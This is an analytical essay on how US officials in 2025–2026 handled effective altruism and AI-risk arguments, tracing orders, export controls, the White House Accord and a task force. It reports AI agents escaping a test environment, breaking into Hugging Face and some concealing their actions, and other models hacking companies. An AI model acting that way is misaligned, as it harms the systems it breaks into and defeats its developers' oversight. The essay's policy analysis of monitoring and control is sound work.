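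A protest might still affect elected officials through their voters. If a blockade outside an AI company's offices annoys the public, a representative has a reason to avoid anyone who might be mistaken for the protesters. An intelligence analyst has no voters and less reason to care. Violence by opponents of AI would probably be more damaging, because security officials would then have to treat part of the movement as a threat rather than only as a source of advice. This is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, and the Washington episodes that reporters have followed most closely concern money and ideas, not protest.

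### How EA became an official enemy

Before 2025, most of the people attacking EA in Washington were outside the executive branch. Under Trump, the White House joined in. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer cult" when he dismissed fears of mass unemployment, as Struyk reports in *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*. By then the insult could apply to almost any pessimism about AI, since the fear of losing one's job to a machine is very old and did not come from EA.

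In October 2025 the administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI, and Anthropic had supported California's new safety law. Sacks accused the company of seeking regulatory capture through fearmongering. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, argued that the EA and AI safety lobby had long been allied with the left and was angry about losing influence. He also accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes both attacks. Both men wanted less regulation and were arguing about particular laws, so the charge of association came after the policy disagreement.

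Sacks went further the next month, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. His evidence included a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides EA spending, so the poll doesn't show that this spending caused the gap in opinion.

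Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, quotes Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, as replying that people mostly worried about cheating, bias and jobs, not the fears the billionaires were paying to promote. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2025, because a poll from autumn 2026, cited by thezvi, found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. By then, though, OpenAI's models had broken into another company and an Anthropic researcher had resigned in public, so voters had reasons for concern that did not come from donors.

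Adelstein also said that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it", and this point has held up better. Likewise, if a wealthy investor such as Sacks thinks the risk is not serious, his wealth isn't an argument against his view.

On 27 February 2026, during the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism (EA) and called its terms of service "defective altruism" (statement reproduced in the EA Forum post *Department of War*). But someone could refuse to help with mass surveillance on civil liberties grounds without having any opinion on EA.

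Less than two months later, other parts of the administration were trying to repair relations with Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). By the end of the month, Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the Pentagon's designation and use Anthropic's most powerful model. Amodei's connections had not changed, and his sister was still married to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist. But the association mattered less now that the administration wanted the model.

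Association may have mattered more for Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. That same April, the Commerce Department chose him to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, and then replaced him with Chris Fall. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account, which is that it decided to go in another direction while he was still completing the hiring process. If Straight Arrow is right, Burns lost the job because of an association. But Anthropic was suing the government, and he might have lost the job even if the company had no connection to EA.

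### The campaign of September 2026

The attacks on effective altruism (EA) became a campaign after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Three days later, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and other industry leaders followed. Scribner (2026) wrote on 15 September, in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, that EA had become a target of top voices in the administration that week. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

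The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Peter Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he at first took it for satire. Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that a White House memo called the movement "globalist" and cult-like, and AFP adds that the memo accused it of putting "shrimp over families". Some effective altruists do care about the suffering of farmed animals, but whether shrimp can suffer has no bearing on whether people can control an advanced AI system.

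*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist leader carried by Hindustan Times, observed that critics who want to accelerate AI find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball", attacking the people who make an argument instead of answering it. The timing supports this. Trump had favoured light regulation since returning to office, and his officials had known about effective altruism for at least a year. They made it a main target when prominent people started asking for a slowdown and the public was paying attention.

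Supporters of the campaign could answer that EA had become more influential and that voters should know who was behind the calls for a slowdown. In October, The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* tried to document this. It looked at Pacing the Frontier, an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies called on the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits had helped organise the letter, and the article linked their leaders and donors to EA through past jobs, political donations, a conference talk and an account on an EA web forum.

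These links are another reason not to count every organisation as a separate voice. But a ten-year-old forum account does not show that anyone planned a campaign in advance. Nor can the network explain the triggering event, since OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face breach. An official who distrusts everyone in the network can read OpenAI's own account instead.

The Review also noted that Anthropic topped Jay Obernolte's 2025–26 list of campaign contributors. Obernolte, the Republican who once joked about evil robots, had just introduced a bill on advanced AI. The donations could have influenced him, but Anthropic could equally have supported him because he was already one of the few members of Congress who understood the subject.

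### When officials share the worry but not the label

Some people who issue the same warnings as effective altruists distance themselves from the movement. Mark Beall led AI policy at the Pentagon before becoming chief executive of Gladstone AI, which warned of extinction in a report for the State Department. He told VentureBeat that many defence officials had been working on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington", and emphasised that Gladstone had taken no philanthropic money. Amodei also says he is not part of the movement.

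These people know officials well, and they behave as though the label would harm them. That is probably the best evidence for ordinary guilt by association, because people have little reason to disown a harmless connection. But it only shows what they expect, and they could be overestimating the harm. Both men also had good reasons to stress their independence that were unrelated to EA's reputation.

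Beall's remark also suggests that EA's reputation gives defence officials no reason to stop worrying about AI if they already had their own reasons to worry. Similarly, security hawks and effective altruists both tend to support export controls on advanced computer chips as a way to limit China's military use of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A hawk can support the controls because of China, regardless of who else supports them. Warnings about loss of control have fewer supporters with independent reasons, so the movement's reputation can damage them more easily.

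The same is true of people, as Matheny's career shows. He was the founding director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, and then joined Biden's White House. The Examiner's later article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, criticizes this network but cautions that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions.

### What the association has cost

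The table sets out the main cases in order.

| Case | Objection | Outcome | Likeliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows, 2023 | Undisclosed interests of an EA funder | Several offices defended their fellows | Some fair discounting, no visible loss |
| RAND and NIST, 2023 | No competition; weak evidence; reportedly EA funding | NIST considered a competitive process | Unclear |
| Paul Christiano, 2024 | EA and longtermist ties, according to anonymous sources | Appointed the next month | Guilt by association, overruled |
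| Cruz's letter to RAND, 2024 | Ties to AI companies and Open Philanthropy | Demand for documents | Attack on a policy he already rejected |
| Anthropic, February to April 2026 | "Defective altruism" | Pentagon ban, then talks with the White House | Attack during a separate dispute |
| Collin Burns, 2026 | Reportedly his ties to Anthropic | Lost the post | Guilt by association, but not clearly with EA |
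| Calls for a slowdown, September 2026 | EA as a cult and an enemy | Official campaign against the movement | Mostly an attack on a policy Trump already rejected |

None of these cases shows that an official who was open to an argument about AI rejected it because effective altruists believed it. The people whom the association hurt, or nearly hurt, were candidates for jobs. This makes sense because reporters and opponents can search an appointee's past, while a minister can use an idea without saying where it came from.

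The cases probably understate the harm. Reporters write about appointments and public attacks, but not about the adviser who was never invited or the memo that an assistant threw away after seeing the funder's name. Such refusals could be common without being recorded. The successes may also mislead, since people such as Matheny and Christiano had unusual expertise that made officials willing to overlook their associations.

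The damage also depends on which official is listening. A Republican appointee in late 2026 who openly agrees with effective altruists is agreeing with people the Pentagon has named as opponents of Americanism. That is a strong reason to avoid being associated with them, whatever the merits of the argument. A Democrat in Congress might even gain from opposing Trump's campaign. After Coxon's resignation, Nate Soares arrived in Washington for a meeting with one representative, and about six members came through the room to ask him questions. Career civil servants and intelligence analysts are supposed to be less exposed to political pressure, but they still write for political superiors who face it.

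More money could make the problem worse. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies go public, and many of them want to spend money on AI safety. He warns that if all this money goes through a few advocacy groups, it will arouse suspicion and provoke a backlash. Spreading it among groups with different politics would help only if those groups were free to disagree with their donors. An official who later discovered that they all had the same funder would have good reason to count them as one source.

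## What moved officials in 2026: arguments, insiders or incidents?

In September 2026 the Trump administration campaigned against effective altruists, and Trump called fears about AI a hoax. By the end of the month he had signed an accord in which six technology companies promised to stop their models from breaking into other people's computers. The period from April to December 2026 is a useful test of what moves officials, because people who rejected the argument about AI risk still acted on part of it.

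Incidents, warnings from insiders, worry about voters and rivalry with China could each explain what officials did in 2026. If officials were responding to incidents, their measures should deal with whatever had just gone wrong. If insiders persuaded them, they should have granted some of the insiders' requests. If they were worried about voters, they should have taken visible steps before the midterm elections on 3 November. If they were motivated by rivalry with China, the effect should appear mostly in what they refused to do.

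### Mythos and the order Trump would not sign

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted who could use it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places AI fellows in federal offices. Fortune (2026) reported that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, joined Bessent in warning them.

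Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back, which made its warning stronger evidence for officials than a speech would have been. The government also did not have to rely on Anthropic's word for long, which helps answer a sceptic who might say that exclusivity is good advertising. By early June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for its own hacking operations, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The danger also fell within Bessent's existing job, since the Treasury has long been responsible for the security of the banking system.

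Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would let the government examine powerful models before their release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting it proposed. The Commerce Department's testing centre meanwhile agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their new models, according to California Insider. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent still thought the work was going too slowly and said so privately.

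Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but called it off a few hours before. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had all spoken to him since the previous night. An anonymous source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) called the order "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

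### The order of 2 June

Twelve days later Trump signed an order after all. Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had revived it, according to Transformer. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The version Trump had refused to sign apparently allowed up to 90 days.

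The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to fall under the scheme, judging them only by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence. Trump's stated reason for the order was that advanced AI strengthens the country but also raises "new national security considerations". He mentioned neither loss of control nor extinction.

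Mythos best explains the order. Anthropic had shown officials a new ability, and a few senior people in the administration kept pressing until Trump accepted a milder version of the order. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the order "a fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration, but thought it was a mistake because it made licensing easier to introduce later.

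The policy analyst Dave Kasten noticed that the order dealt only with what happens when a company is preparing to release a model, which left out internal use. Anthropic had released Mythos internally about a month before the government knew of it, and the breach of Hugging Face in July began in a company's own tests.

### Control, but by whom?

On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced Biden's NSM-25. Its main purpose is to get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster. Trump complained that earlier administrations had created "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" while America's competitors kept building their own military AI.

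However, the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) also requires these systems to be "steerable" and "controllable". A steerable system is one whose internal behaviour people can shape so that it pursues the objectives they give it, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. A controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told commanders to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. Five months later, Trump told the agencies to prioritise research on making AI steerable and controllable.

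Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, trace much of the memorandum to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so no incident or outside campaign is needed to explain it. Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company could disable or alter a system the military depends on without the government's approval. The same paragraph of the memorandum addresses both suppliers that can switch off a weapon and weapons that misbehave. Either could prevent a commander from getting the intended result. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity with Biden's policy than change. Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, pointed out that the memorandum leaves open who decides what the military may lawfully do with AI.

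### A tip about a jailbreak

Officials took their most forceful step of the period a week later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers knew a way round the models' safeguards. One of the Commerce Department's legal grounds for the controls was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would benefit. Ten days earlier, Trump had said that his testing scheme created no compulsory licence, but export law gave the department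 another way to impose one.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the concern in any detail. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and said it turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down. But the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Either the danger was smaller than officials had feared, or they became satisfied within 18 days that Anthropic had it under control.

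A private tip from a company, with little public evidence behind it, moved officials further than any published argument about catastrophe had. The tip described a cyberweapon that foreign spies might obtain, and officials already had a law for that. But a warning can persuade officials quickly even if it isn't a good one.

### The breach and a slow response

In the second week of July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that some tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI did not know about the attack for a week. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI later concluded its alignment had failed as much as its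 security.

The attack was far better evidence than a forecast because the victim and the culprit both described it, and OpenAI surely wished it had never happened. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then studied about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written.

The White House nevertheless did little at first. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Members of Congress reacted faster, though their actions did not oblige anyone to do anything differently. Within days Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. On 31 July House Homeland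 Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and criticised it for apparently failing to notice the attack as it happened.

On 4 August administration officials briefed the leading companies on a finished testing framework. Companies could choose to let reviewers examine a model's cyber abilities for up to 30 days before its release, according to the Center for AI Safety. The June order had set a deadline of 1 August, so the framework would have appeared at about that time without the breach. The breach also did little to change its content. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the final version had no process for reporting incidents to the public. Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET had already pointed out in Fortune (2026) that no existing policy on the risks of advanced models would have required OpenAI to tell the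 public, or even the government, what had happened.

If incidents alone were enough to move this administration, it should have moved in August. By 6 August, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had hacked into three companies' systems. That day, the Reuters reporters Rozen and Alper wrote that Democrats and conservative allies of Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, were blaming the weak response on the president's ties to the technology industry. Trump said he was looking at controls.

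### Insiders warn and officials scoff

The September warnings came from people who build AI. More than 1,300 AI company staff signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Dario Amodei then published an essay on 12 September calling for a slowdown, and Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right".

Under the odds model, some of these warnings should have carried a lot of weight. Coxon gave up a job to make his warning. Musk runs a competing laboratory and had spoken to Trump just before the president abandoned the May order, so few people would have expected him to support a slowdown in September.

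Officials rejected the argument anyway. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, dismissed the fears as a "doom loop". Sacks told Fox News that Coxon's warning was part of a media operation "designed to scare the public", according to the New York Times journalists Sanger and Volz. A few days later Trump told a technology conference in Los Angeles by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that he also conceded on the call that "we have to be careful".

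The Pentagon's Cameron Stanley gave a more serious reply on 23 September, when he warned against "unilateral disarmament". By then, up to two million people a week were using the Pentagon's AI platform, according to MeriTalk, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used AI across the department before the platform existed. If their tools stopped improving while China's did not, an official in Stanley's position would have to explain why to all of them.

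Sanger and Volz contrast this with the "1 percent doctrine". After the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney feared that Pakistani scientists might help al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, and held that the government had to act even if the chance was remote. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had just put the risk of mass extinction from AI above 10%, but his estimate led to no such doctrine. Cheney was dealing with a known enemy and a weapon that everyone agreed could exist. Acting on his fear also did not require the United States to give up a lead over a rival, whereas Trump's officials thought an AI slowdown would.

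Officials did not always say in public what they thought. Michael Garcia, who left a senior policy post at the cyber defence agency CISA in June, said there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He had seen technology executives phone Trump to complain about a possible policy, which was then changed or dropped. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross Trump.

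### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" and signed a one-page White House Accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Under its terms, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor the abilities and alignment of its models and ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that these controls work, and an independent board committee will oversee both.

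The Accord is voluntary, though its signatories accept that turning it into law later "may make sense". Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

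Amodei and the staff who signed the letter had asked for a slower pace, but the Accord does not slow anything down. Its promise about unintended access describes almost exactly what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done. The incidents therefore shaped the Accord's content more than the insiders' argument did.

The timing suggests causes other than the breach. Trump signed the Accord 70 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, but only 17 days after Amodei's essay and 35 days before the midterms. Until early September, many lawmakers had associated AI mainly with unpopular data centres. Then Coxon resigned, and members of both parties began proposing investigations. In one poll, 57% of Americans said Trump had handled AI poorly and 23% said he had handled it well. The Accord gave him something to show voters without passing a law or annoying the industry. No official gave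 the election as a reason, but officials would be unlikely to do so even if it were one, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, who succeeded Tulsi Gabbard as director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael and two other officials. Trump said the aim was to keep America ahead, but his choice of Clayton also put a member of the security establishment in charge of AI policy.

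The task force held its first meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to make recommendations. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last topic covers at least part of the problem of loss of control. Members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV. The broadcaster CNA reported that Sacks is to lead the risk study, so he will help judge how serious the evidence is. He had just accused Coxon's side of scaring the public.

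Michael's job is to design a system through which AI laboratories give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. This became urgent because of a recent embarrassment between May and August, when agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders told AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

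Clayton went further on 17 October, citing the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). He said that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". This is the clearest case in the period of an official naming an incident as the reason for a policy. In August the White House had left public reporting out of its framework.

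The twenty unfinished forms in the visa case did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, yet Clayton's response was firmer than anything the White House had said in July. One likely reason is that this case affected the government itself. Another is that it followed several others, so it was harder to treat as a freak accident. Clayton also had a new task force that needed an assignment.

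### After the election

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. The task force met again that month to discuss how to persuade banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, including those that agents launched without being told to. Michael described progress on national standards for developers' own reports. Companies often keep quiet about attacks because they fear being sued, and the 2015 law that protects those who share information about cyber threats was due to lapse in early December.

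Pressure from voters cannot fully explain this meeting, because the election was already over. But Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings from January, which gives the White House a reason to have something to show them.

On 3 December officials met the six companies again and agreed deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor "the alignment of models" to keep them from entering other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January it is to have minimum standards for these controls, and its board committee should have met. The promises are more useful than the Accord alone because anyone can check in February whether the companies have kept them, though it will be much harder to check whether the controls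 work.

The security establishment's own use of AI caused a different kind of harm in the same months. The Intercept reported in September that an AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly flagged a Chinese ship. Such a mistake could be serious in a crisis, but the Accord covers only companies, and the task force's published plans concern laboratories, infrastructure and law enforcement. NSPM-11 does require the government's own systems to be reliable, but Trump had signed it three months before the report. Clayton said a company is responsible when its product hacks a website, but no official seems to have drawn a lesson as publicly from the mistake about the ship.

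### What best explains each step

| Date in 2026 | Step | What came before | Reason officials gave | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump drops the testing order | Calls with Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks | The lead over China | Lobbying, helped by rivalry with China |
| 2 June | Voluntary testing order | Mythos | New security considerations | Insiders, in Anthropic and the administration |
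| 5 June | NSPM-11 | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Faster adoption, less dependence on one supplier | Rivalry and the dispute |
| 12 June | Export directive | A company's tip about a jailbreak | Foreign military intelligence | An insider's tip and fear of rivals |
| 4 August | Testing framework | The June order, then the breach | None published | The June timetable |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Incidents, the staff letter, Coxon and Amodei | Companies' responsibility for safety | Incidents for the content, public pressure for the timing |
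| October | Plans for incident reporting | Anthropic's visa applications | Late notification | Incidents |
| November and December | Talks on reporting attacks, dates for the Accord | The election and earlier incidents | Carrying out the Accord, getting attacks reported | Incidents, perhaps with an eye on the new Congress |

The last column is a judgement, and the causes are hard to separate. The breach gave Coxon, Amodei and the letter's signatories a recent example, and it gave voters a reason to listen to them. So although the breach seemed to have little effect in August, it may have had a considerable effect in September through the insiders. There is no way to test whether the breach or Coxon mattered more.

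Still, the order of events shows that warnings about models' own behaviour were not enough by themselves to move this administration. Before July, officials acted on what people might do with AI, or on what a supplier might do to the military. They asked companies to control the behaviour of their own models only after some of those models had attacked somebody, though insiders had been warning about such behaviour for years.

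Arguments had more effect on the previous president. Five months after the extinction statement of 2023, Biden told companies to report the results of their safety tests, although he had no incident like the Hugging Face breach to cite. Incidents may matter most when a president starts out unsympathetic to the arguments.

Competition with China better explains what officials refused. Trump cited it when he dropped the May order, and he and Stanley both cited it as a reason not to slow down. It was less of an obstacle to audits and incident reports, which do not obviously threaten the United States' lead. In November Trump even discussed joint guardrails with Xi Jinping.

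### How officials rejected the argument and acted on part of it

Emil Michael mocked the "doom loop" in September and was designing an early-warning system for AI laboratories by mid-October. He could do both without changing his mind, because the insiders' argument makes three separate claims: AI agents already do harmful things their developers never intended, more capable systems could do this on a catastrophic scale, and companies should therefore slow down. An official can accept the first claim, which the companies have confirmed, and think the rest is fantasy. Trump called the idea of robots taking over the world a "hoax", but someone who agrees with him can still want OpenAI to keep its agents out of other people's computers.

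The part that officials accepted was also undemanding enough for a sceptic to support, and incident reports are useful against ordinary hackers too. A slowdown makes sense only to someone who thinks the danger is large or expects China to slow down as well.

Clayton's language made the first claim easier to accept. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites. He was treating the agents as a faulty product, which officials have plenty of experience handling. They can demand a repair, and Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. Officials can accept the claim without discussing superintelligence or conceding a point to effective altruists, whom the Pentagon was posting slogans against that month.

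Politics probably accounts for the rest of the gap between speech and action. Trump's public remarks reassured investors and the executives who call him, while the Accord was a response to voters who wanted guardrails. Officials below him could work on reporting and audits without contradicting him, as long as they called it responsibility and kept it voluntary. Judging from IST's survey, many security practitioners privately think loss of control is quite likely, and any of them in the administration could work on the problem this way.

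The faulty-product approach leaves out what most worries people such as Amodei, a loss of control that nobody can reverse. Recalling a car after the first few crashes works because those crashes were small and the cars can still be retrieved. The Accord's audits might catch some dangerous behaviour earlier, if the auditors know what to look for. But a reporting system helps only after something has gone wrong, so it offers little protection if the first serious loss of control is permanent.
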